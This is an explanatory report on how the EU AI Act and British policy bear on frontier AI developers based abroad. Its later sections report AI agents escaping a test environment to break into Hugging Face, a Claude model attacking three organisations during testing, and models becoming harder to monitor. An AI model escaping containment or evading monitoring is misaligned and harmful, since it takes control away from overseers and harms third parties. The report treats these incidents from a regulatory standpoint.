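# Lighter frontier AI safety rules at home when models must meet stricter rules abroad

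## When foreign rules bind a company and when they do not

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Laws usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them. A jurisdiction's frontier-safety regime is the set of laws, voluntary agreements and public bodies through which it tries to limit severe risks from these models, such as major accidents, disruption of critical services and large-scale harm to public health.

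The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful models to identify and reduce risks to society at large, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). The US federal government, Britain and China have all chosen lighter regulation, according to Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing for AI companies. But only a few companies build frontier models, and the large American ones sell much the same product in most of the world. If a government has few rules of its own, the models its citizens use may therefore already meet another government's rules. That depends on which rules apply to which company, and on which response the company finds cheapest.

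People who argue about "driving AI companies away" can mean different things. A rule might move a company's headquarters, its training runs (the months of computation in large data centres that produce a model), or the staff who test models and study their risks. Or it might change only which countries get the model, when, and with which features. One company can have its head office in San Francisco, train in Texas, employ safety researchers in London and launch in Tokyo a month before Paris. A rule that delays the Paris launch need not move any of the safety researchers out of London.

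### Sale, territory and home state

A market-access rule applies because a company offers a model in a jurisdiction, wherever the company made it. The AI Act is mainly a rule of this kind, since it covers providers "wherever based" who place models on the EU market, according to Slaughter and May's summary. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on large online platforms, is an even clearer example because its strictest tier depends on the number of users. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had passed the threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU and had until the end of December to meet extra duties, with fines of up to 6 per cent of global revenue for failure. These duties apply even though OpenAI is based in California.

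A territorial rule applies because an activity takes place inside a jurisdiction. Suppose a country required a licence for every training run above a certain size in its data centres. A foreign company renting those data centres would need the licence even if it had no local customers, while a local company that trained abroad would not need one.

A home-state rule binds any developer based in, or controlled from, the jurisdiction that made it, wherever the developer's customers are. Under anti-bribery law, for example, an American company that bribes an official in another country can face prosecution in the United States. Export controls can similarly bind a developer's foreign sales, and the US government's export order of June 2026 applied them to AI models.

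Statutes often combine these hooks. A law can cover everyone who sells in a country and also everyone who has a head office there. The rest of the argument depends on which hook applies to a particular company for a particular duty, because a company would have to avoid each hook in a different way.

### Following EU rules where no law requires it

Companies sometimes go further than the law requires and apply one jurisdiction's rules to customers in another. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, named this the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and later a book, because the EU supplies most of the known cases. The term now covers several different things, and Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates four "Brussels effects". The first is extraterritorial application, where EU law itself reaches a foreign company. This is a market-access rule, so an American developer that follows the AI Act for its customers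 in France is obeying the law.

The de facto Brussels effect occurs when companies follow EU rules for customers outside the EU, such as those in Canada or Australia, because one compliant product is cheaper than two versions. The de jure Brussels effect occurs when other governments copy EU rules into their own law.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) gives the fullest account of how both might work for AI. Its forecasts are based on a draft of the AI Act that differs somewhat from the final law, but the mechanism does not depend on the draft's details.

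Siegmann and Anderljung describe four routes to the de jure effect. Governments may copy EU law because they think it is good law, as China did when it used the EU's chemicals regulation as a blueprint. The EU may promote its rules in international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. It may also make trade or market access conditional on equivalent rules. Finally, companies that already follow EU rules everywhere may lobby their own governments to impose them on domestic rivals. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one EU measure that had clearly spread through lobbying, a scheme for environmental audits. There are hints of such lobbying in AI, though. TechTarget reported that OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asking him to align the state's rules for frontier models with the EU's. Governments have copied the AI Act unevenly so far. Slaughter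 and May says that South Korea's law and a Brazilian bill resemble it, and that some American states have legislated on similar topics.

### Five conditions for the de facto effect

A company facing a new EU rule has to decide whether to stay in the EU market and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too. The de facto effect occurs only if the company does both. Siegmann and Anderljung build on Bradford's list to name five conditions that make the effect more likely.

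Market size comes first in their account. Companies are reluctant to abandon a market that is large in absolute terms, and a market that is large relative to the rest of the world makes it less worthwhile to run a separate product for everybody else. They estimate the EU's share of the world AI market at no less than 15 per cent, based on three rough measures: Europe's share of AI spending in 2021 (about 20 per cent), its share of the software market (22 per cent) and its share of world GDP (15 per cent). The companies also have to be multinational, and in this respect frontier AI looks much more like chemicals than metals. EU chemicals rules spread widely because chemical firms sell across borders, while EU rules on metals did not spread because that industry is mostly regional.

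The EU's rules must also be stricter than those elsewhere on at least one point, or they would not change what companies do outside the EU. And they must be compatible with other countries' laws, since a product that meets EU rules but breaks South Korean law cannot be the single version a company sells worldwide.

Siegmann and Anderljung use "regulatory capacity" to mean the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish those who ignore them. Poorly written rules make compliance more expensive and can make the product worse. The 2021 draft of the AI Act required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which is close to impossible. If enforcement is weak, a company that expects no penalty can ignore the rules even inside the EU, and then there is no compliant product to sell abroad. The draft set heavy fines, but the Commission, the EU's executive, expected each member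 state to hire only 1 to 25 extra people to enforce the Act, which critics thought was far too few.

Demand has to be inelastic, meaning that customers keep buying when a rule raises the price or lowers the quality. Inside the EU, this keeps the market worth serving. As Siegmann and Anderljung put it, diners do not emigrate because restaurants have become more expensive, though a hedge fund may well buy its derivatives outside the EU. Outside the EU, inelastic demand means customers will accept a product designed around foreign rules. They may even prefer it if they see EU compliance as a sign of quality.

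The last condition is the cost of keeping two versions, which may matter most for AI. That cost depends largely on how early in development the versions have to diverge. A developer can easily show a chat disclaimer in one country and hide it in another, but a rule about what goes into training could force it to train two models. Siegmann and Anderljung call this early split "early forking", and they thought general-purpose models might see a de facto effect where compliance required it. They expected little of the effect to reach China, partly because companies that sell separate products in different regions have already paid much of this cost.

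### The choice as a small model

Siegmann and Anderljung treat the second decision as a comparison of profits outside the EU. If the company sells the compliant product there, it earns that product's revenue minus the running costs of compliance. If it sells a separate product, it earns that product's revenue minus the cost of meeting other countries' rules and of maintaining two products. The fixed cost of complying with EU law does not affect the comparison, because the company has already paid it to stay in the EU market.

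Four quantities are enough to capture the whole choice:

- K is the cost of complying with the strict market's rule.
- L is the loss from using the compliant version everywhere, such as lost sales or extra running costs.
- D is the cost of keeping two versions.
- P is the profit from the strict market before any compliance costs.

Selling one version everywhere costs K + L, and selling two versions costs K + D. Leaving the strict market costs P, the profit given up. The company takes the cheapest option. The three cases below are invented, and their units could be millions of dollars a year.

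| Invented case | P | K | L | D | One version (K + L) | Two versions (K + D) | Leaving (P) | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild rule, hard to separate | 200 | 20 | 10 | 50 | **30** | 70 | 200 | One version |
| Unpopular rule, easy to separate | 200 | 20 | 90 | 5 | 110 | **25** | 200 | Two versions |
| Very expensive rule | 200 | 250 | 10 | 50 | 260 | 300 | **200** | Exit |

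K is the same whether the company offers one version or two, so the choice between them depends only on whether L is smaller than D. A costly rule can therefore spread around the world if nobody outside the EU minds it and separating the versions is difficult, while a cheap rule can stop at the border. K does affect whether the company stays in the market, since it leaves when K plus the smaller of L and D is greater than P.

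In the first case, citizens of a country with lighter rules get the compliant product without any domestic law, but their government has no say in what counts as compliant. In the second, domestic law decides what they get. In the third, they keep the unaltered product and the company leaves the strict market, so the strict regulator loses its influence abroad. If the regulator cut the cost of compliance in this third case from 250 to below 190, the company would return and sell the compliant version to everyone.

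The model is crude in two ways. It assumes that the strict market enforces its rules, but a company could also stay and ignore them, at a cost equal to the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. It also treats the product as a single thing, while companies choose duty by duty, and this matters a great deal for frontier safety. If a developer tests an AI model for dangerous capabilities to satisfy European rules, the version it sells in Canada has been tested too, so L for that duty is close to zero. Filters that block certain requests are different because a company can in principle switch them on or off by country.

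Release timing is probably the easiest thing for a developer to vary between markets. A developer that finishes its paperwork for one market late can release the same model elsewhere in the meantime, without building a second version. Siegmann and Anderljung thought suppliers might respond to EU rules by launching in other markets first. A country outside the EU can therefore receive a model that meets EU rules in nearly every respect before the EU does.

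### One watermarking duty, two answers

The closest thing to a natural experiment came in the second half of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the same EU rule. The AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that a machine can recognise it. Both companies began using watermarks, which are faint statistical patterns in a model's choice of words, but they made opposite choices about whether to use them outside the EU.

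Anthropic applied its watermark in every country. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives EU law as the reason for watermarking and a technical reason for doing it globally: "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region." It also reports that internal tests found no effect on quality. In the model's terms, D was high and L, by Anthropic's account, was low. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic still promises marking wherever Claude is available, and the list of covered models now extends to Claude Fable 5.2.

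OpenAI announced in October that it would watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, only in the EU. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as "not making text watermarking a global default at launch". Business customers who use the models through OpenAI's API can turn the watermark on in any country, but it is off by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The company evidently could separate its users by region and saw some drawback in giving everyone the EU version.

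Neither company has published figures for L or D, so their places in the model are inferred from what they did and said. Slaughter and May suspect that Anthropic's decision had more to do with limited computing power than with any wish to export EU rules, since serving different versions of a model to different regions can be extremely compute-intensive. They also describe anger among developers who didn't want any watermark in their output, which suggests that L was not zero for Anthropic either. OpenAI's answer is what Siegmann and Anderljung's framework predicts. A watermark is added when the model picks its words, long after training, so creating separate versions at that stage should cost little. That makes Anthropic's difficulty surprising, and the company has said it will keep evaluating other approaches. If the de facto effect rests on this engineering problem, it may end when someone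 solves it.

Broader surveys are hard to interpret. The Thomson Reuters Foundation collected data on 2,973 companies and found that 47 per cent of those citing the AI Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). The foundation called this evidence of a Brussels effect, though "not yet broad-based". It is weak evidence of a de facto Brussels effect, in which companies choose to follow EU rules outside the EU too. A Japanese or American firm has to comply with the Act for its European customers anyway, and citing the Act in a disclosure does not show whether the firm follows it for customers elsewhere.

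The evidence on the other side is also flawed. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI developers' privacy policies still follow the vocabulary of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, but show only "faint traces" of the AI Act. Only Mistral, a French company, mentioned the Act explicitly, in a supplementary document. But privacy policies are more likely to reflect the GDPR than a law about model safety, and the study came out before most of the AI Act's enforcement system began operating in August 2026. Perhaps more telling, The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American firms responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their EU-facing services or building Europe-specific versions.

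### What a company escapes by moving

None of the three options in the model involves relocating. Suppose a developer that sells in the EU moves its headquarters from Paris to Zurich and its training runs from France to Texas. It still has EU customers, so every market-access rule that applied before the move still applies. The developer can escape those rules only if it stops selling in the EU, which is the exit option and costs P.

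A company that moves escapes the old location's territorial and home-state rules, but market-access rules still apply. Let T, H and S be the yearly costs of the territorial, home-state and market-access rules, and let M be the cost of the move, spread over the same years. Staying costs S + T + H, and moving to a place with no territorial or home-state rules of its own costs S + M. S cancels, so the company gains by moving only if T + H is greater than M. If the new location has such rules, their cost is added to M.

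Another example with invented numbers shows how little S matters to the decision to relocate. With S at 30, T at 15, H at 10 and M at 60, staying costs 55 and moving costs 90, a gap of 35. If the EU makes its market-access rules far more burdensome and S rises to 130, staying costs 155 and moving costs 190, so the gap is still 35. The developer has a new reason to object to the EU's rules, and perhaps to leave the EU market, but no new reason to relocate.

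Being able to move only part of its operations affects a company's relocation decision more than stricter market rules do. A company that dislikes a territorial rule on training can rent computing power abroad and leave its head office and researchers where they are. If that costs 5 in the example and saves all of T, which is 15, the company will do it, even though a full relocation would lose money. Home-state rules are harder to avoid this way because they depend on who controls the company. They still apply if the training runs move overseas, and may still apply if the company changes its registered address.

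By the same arithmetic, a government with lighter rules can keep its own T and H low, which may matter when a developer is choosing where to put a data centre or a research office, but it cannot lower S for a company that also wants European customers. A strict government can make its safety duties conditions of market access without giving developers a reason to leave, but requiring a licence for local training runs does give them one.

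## The EU AI Act's duties for developers based elsewhere

Because the AI Act mainly regulates access to the EU market, a developer in California that sells to Europeans has much the same duties as one in Paris. Those duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, so there are only four months of enforcement to assess.

### Two layers of duties

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the basic duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which are models that can perform a wide range of tasks. A provider must:

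- keep technical documentation on the model's design, training, data and energy use, and hand it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider has no base there.

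Developers of free, open-source models may skip the documentation and the representative, though they still need the copyright policy and the summary.

Providers of systemic-risk models, including open-source developers, have four further duties. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce risks to the EU as a whole, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

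The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (basic arithmetic steps). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a fragment of a word) of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters crosses the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens (6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it matches the most advanced models, and a provider above it can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies. The Commission uses a threshold a hundred times lower, 10^23 FLOP, as a rough guide to whether a model is general-purpose at all.

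Neither threshold depends on where the computers are. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. A company that plans to sell a model in the EU may therefore have to notify the Commission while it is still training the model in Texas.

These duties fall mainly on the few companies that train frontier models, because companies that adapt somebody else's model are mostly exempt. A British firm that fine-tunes an American model and sells the result in Germany becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, it only has to document its own changes.

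### What counts as placing a model on the market

The duties apply once a provider places a model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time in the course of business, whether paid or free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret this broadly. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, gives the Commission's examples, which include access through an API, a cloud service, an app store or a chatbot on a website. Uploading a model to a public repository for download also counts. A Chinese developer that posts its model to such a repository has therefore entered the EU market, even if it has never sought European customers.

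A company can stay outside the Act by keeping its model out of the EU, which is the exit option in the cost model above. Another law firm guide, Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, advises American providers who want this option to exclude EU use in their contracts.

The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. This matters most for the last item on the Commission's list, which concerns models a company uses internally.

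### Models that a company keeps to itself

Developers often use their best models in-house before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. The issue became urgent in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) built on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident, according to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš (2026) quotes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

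The Act has no explicit rule on models used only internally. The Commission considers a model used internally to be placed on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Weil concludes that purely internal use generally falls outside the Act when neither condition holds. A model that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot might meet the first condition, depending on how strictly a court reads "essential".

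Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out a broader argument. If it is right, the model duties can begin when a developer's staff start using a system built on the model, even if no customer ever does. The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which combines a model with software, tools and permissions. Developers rarely use a bare model internally, because a model needs tools and access before it can write software or run experiments. The Act covers providers who put a system into service, which it defines to include supplying the system "for own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market.

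The words "in the Union" are a problem for this argument, because engineers in San Francisco are not using their internal model in the Union. Pistillo finds possible links to Europe through staff in a company's EU offices, or through research results that the head office shares with them, but accepts that the phrase is unclear. If these links trigger the Act, a company can cut them by keeping its unreleased models away from its EU offices. The duty would then work like a rule on employing researchers in the EU, and would make London or Zurich slightly more attractive places to employ them.

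The Act's wording on models also supports Pistillo's argument less than its wording on systems does. The Act covers general-purpose models when a provider places them on the market, and its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Pistillo needs Recital 97 to get around this. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override one, and Recital 97 excludes internal uses that meet neither of the Commission's two conditions.

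Two research exemptions make it harder to tell when the Act applies. One covers models and systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads it narrowly, drawing on the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. On this reading, a small model for studying how neural networks work would qualify, but a system that speeds up work on the company's next product would not. A developer's lawyers could argue for a broader reading by citing the GDPR, where scientific research includes technological development and privately funded work.

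The other exemption covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An agent's escape from a laboratory fits this definition poorly.

A developer that intends to sell its model in the EU has less room to argue that the Act's duties don't apply before release, because its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers the model's whole life, including development. Whether the duties apply is hardest to determine for models that a company never intends to sell.

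### Copyright when training happened abroad

Under Recital 106 of the Act, every provider on the EU market should comply with the copyright duty, wherever in the world the copying for training took place. The stated aim is to stop developers from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under looser copyright rules elsewhere.

One weakness in the claim is that copyright normally applies country by country. Copying web pages onto a server in Texas is a matter for American law, and the recital does not make it an infringement in France. The article itself requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for the opt-outs that rightsholders use to reserve their work from data mining. Read strictly, this does not require the policy to cover copying that EU law does not govern, but a reading that gives weight to the recital would require developers to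 respect those opt-outs wherever they train.

If the broader reading prevails, a developer cannot easily confine this duty to Europe. It would have to train a second model to offer Canadian customers one trained on works that European rightsholders had withheld. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking", and it means copyright may change models worldwide more than some of the safety duties do.

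### Which safety commitments a company can confine to Europe

Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the Code of Practice or by other adequate means. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies to systemic-risk models and contains ten commitments. The table sorts these commitments by where their effects fall, assuming that a developer sells the same underlying model in every country.

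| Commitment | What the developer does | Where it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety framework | Writes and follows a policy for managing severe risks | Everywhere |
| 2. Risk identification | Works out which severe risks the model could create | Everywhere |
| 3. Risk analysis | Tests the model, studies how harm could occur and monitors it after release | Everywhere |
| 4. Risk acceptance | Goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable | Development everywhere; release can differ by country |
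| 5. Safety mitigations | Reduces risks through training, filters or limits on access | Training everywhere; filters and access can differ by country |
| 6. Security mitigations | Protects the model against theft | Everywhere |
| 7. Model reports | Describes the model, its risks and its safeguards to the AI Office | Europe |
| 8. Responsibility | Assigns staff and resources to managing risks | Everywhere |
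| 9. Incident reporting | Tracks serious incidents and informs the authorities | Tracking everywhere; reporting in Europe |
| 10. Documentation | Keeps records and publishes summaries where needed | Records for Europe; summaries open to anyone |

Security is the clearest case of a duty that no company can confine to the EU. A thief who copies a model from a server in Oregon gets the same file that European customers use, so protecting only the servers in Frankfurt would be pointless. The effect of safety mitigations outside the EU is the hardest to predict, because the Code leaves developers some choice of method. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes it for everyone, but developers can vary filters by country.

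Under Commitment 4, signatories agree not to continue developing, selling or using a model if its risks are unacceptable, but each signatory writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. Two companies could therefore get the same test results and reach different decisions without either breaking the Code.

The reports under commitment 7 are valuable to a regulator and easy to withhold from others. Pistillo quotes measures that require them to cover how the developer has used the model to build, oversee or evaluate other models, and how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. A government that relies on the EU's rules gets a model that has been through the required tests, but it has no right to these reports. It would have to ask the company or the Commission for them, or pass its own law to require them.

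### Who signed the Code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Although it signed, Google said in July 2025 that the Act and the Code could slow Europe's development of AI, and it worried about departures from EU copyright law and exposing trade secrets.

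Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security. It said it supported AI safety but thought other parts of the Act and the Code harmed innovation, and it called the copyright terms overreach. The burden of compliance may also have mattered, because the copyright duty could restrict what xAI trains on for every market, while the safety chapter mostly calls for work that frontier developers already do.

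Meta refused to sign the Code at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has to meet the Act's duties and show compliance in some other way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission has promised signatories more trust, while other companies should expect more frequent and detailed requests for information. In the first year, the AI Office also treated signatories' incomplete compliance as a sign of good faith.

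### What the Commission can do

The AI Office's powers escalate in three steps, according to Christoph. It can first demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the source code. Finally, it can require the provider to fix a problem or, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make legally binding.

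Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would be more than 9 billion euros. Article 101 of the Act sets the same 3 per cent ceiling for companies that ignore an information request or block an evaluation, although Christoph gives the ceiling for those failures as 1 per cent.

Whether this is enough to change a company's decisions depends on how much it sells in the EU. If Europe provides a fifth of its revenue, the maximum fine equals 15 per cent of one year's European sales. Most companies would rather pay that than leave the market. An order to withdraw the model is a far greater threat, because it ends the model's sales in the EU.

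### Four months of enforcement

Wilson Sonsini, an American law firm, notes that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these fail. The Office soon sent its first formal requests. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and adds that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their additional duties.

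More than 30 providers received requests, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some questions were about safety, while those about copyright and transparency went particularly to companies that had skipped the voluntary talks or had not published a training summary. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded developers that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

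The most serious cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

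Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not announced any fines under these powers or ordered any model off the market.

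These cases will test the argument about internal use. Lawyers told the press in October that the Act doesn't reach the two incidents because both happened during tests, which they said the research exemption covers. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If this view is right, a company that sells in Europe could be held responsible there for what happens in its test environments in California. Otherwise, European regulators can do little about some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development, and countries relying on EU law have the same gap in oversight.

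### Limits in staff and political room

The AI Office had 145 staff in July, a Commission official told Soares. Its regulation and compliance team had 34 people and its AI safety team 38. There are more than 30 providers to question, so the office has about one compliance official per company, although a handful of frontier developers probably account for most of the work. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

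A small office has to rely on what companies tell it. Uuk reports that several campaign groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, told EU leaders in a letter that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Without that ability, a company that underestimated its model's risks could submit complete paperwork and attract little attention.

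American politics also makes a large fine risky. When the Commission announced an 890 million euro fine on Google under a different digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission may be freer to impose large fines now that the Democrats have won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms. The Financial Times reported that the EU has renewed its push for a global AI agreement since then. But Trump can still respond to a fine with trade measures.

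The EU has already relaxed other parts of the Act. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law adopted in July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It left the duties on general-purpose models and the new enforcement powers intact, as Wilson Sonsini explains. Frontier developers therefore got very little from it. The Omnibus also tightened the Act by banning AI apps that create sexually explicit images of people without their consent, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists among the prohibited practices. The Commission's original proposal would also have put the AI Office in sole charge of many AI systems built on their makers' own models, giving the same staff more work.

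### Has the Act changed what companies do?

In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than 4.2 million Hugging Face repository cards, the pages where developers describe their models, datasets and apps. They found 1,394 that mentioned the Act, or 0.033 per cent. About four in five of those were short statements about compliance or responsibility, which usually concerned who was responsible rather than how anyone had complied. They also found 41 relevant discussions and 132 relevant records of changes to files.

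These very low figures are weak evidence that developers are ignoring the Act. Most people who publish on Hugging Face are not frontier developers, and many have few or no duties under the Act. A developer can also publish a training summary without naming the law that requires it. The study covers a single period, ending in early September 2026, about a month after fines became possible. Without an earlier count, it cannot show whether mentions are rising.

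One case in the study did change what people can use. The owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, retired both and cited the Act's coming requirements. But in the same message it described the decision as part of tidying up its range of models, so the Act may only have sped up the retirement of old products.

The timing suggests that the Act codified much of what the largest developers already did. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks for managing severe risks in 2023, Google DeepMind in 2024, and Meta in February 2025, all before the final Code of July 2025, though Meta later refused to sign it. The companies had also begun testing for dangerous capabilities before the Code, so commitments 1 to 3 probably changed their practices less than the length of those commitments suggests.

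The Act's influence is easier to see in duties that had no voluntary equivalent. Before the law required it, companies had little reason to appoint EU representatives or publish training summaries on a Commission template. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Act also led to the new text watermarks, though OpenAI applies them by default only in the EU.

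The Act might preserve safety work that would otherwise shrink. A company can abandon a voluntary policy when a competitor pulls ahead, but abandoning a duty under the Act exposes it to a fine. A comparison of dates would miss this effect because nothing visible would change, and outsiders cannot easily check for it because the full reports to the AI Office are confidential. The replies from OpenAI and Anthropic should describe changes in their safety practices. Even the Commission will struggle to tell how much of the improvement is due to the Act, because those changes followed embarrassing security failures and California has its own law on frontier models.

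## Britain: a testing institute without a frontier AI law

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament by the minister for AI. That is more than twice the size of the AI safety team at the EU's AI Office. But AISI can test a model only if the developer agrees, and the developer can release the model whatever the tests find. The AI Office can evaluate a model against its developer's wishes and order it off the market.

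### How the promised bill slipped away

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up a £100 million taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. Sunak did not want to rush into regulating a technology the state barely understood, so his government hired experts first. At an international summit at Bletchley Park, also in November, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, though no law required them to.

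During the 2024 election campaign, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, mentioned the idea but listed no bill for it. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate the following year to make the testing agreements legally binding and to put AISI at arm's length from ministers.

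No such bill appeared in 2025. Press reports that year said ministers delayed it to stay in step with the new Trump administration, and later decided to wait for a wider law that would also cover copyright. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no frontier AI bill either. Officials had worked on plans for compulsory tests before release, but that work lapsed before Andy Burnham's government took over.

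Burnham's ministers have sent mixed signals. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that in early September they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Days later, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, they declined to back a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but left room for narrower measures. Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should cover.

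In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but not to rely on law alone. He compared AISI to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The comparison is a good argument for hiring experts but a weaker one for leaving them without powers, since the inspectors had a legal right to enter mills and AISI has no legal right to examine models.

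### Testing by consent

A developer that cooperates with AISI usually gives it access to a new model shortly before launch. The testers check whether the model can help with dangerous work in biology or chemistry and whether it can break into simulated computer networks. They also look for ways around its safeguards. AISI reports its findings to the developer, which can then fix any problems, delay the launch or carry on as planned.

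The public learns about some of this work, but often too late to influence a release. AISI and its American counterpart published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, when both models were already on sale. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI more recently found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours. In October its scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

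AISI has a large budget for a safety institute, which it put at £66 million a year in 2025, and it also funds research outside government. In 2024 it announced £8.5 million in grants for research on protecting society from AI risks. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. The project's partners included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, so AISI shares a research fund with a company whose models it tests. A country can use funding like this to attract safety researchers without placing any duty on developers.

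AISI has few powers. It cannot decide how long tests last, or require a developer to hand over a model, provide a version without safeguards, or report an incident. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, but had no equivalent duty to tell AISI. If AISI considers a model too dangerous to release and its developer disagrees, the developer decides.

### The committee's ten gaps

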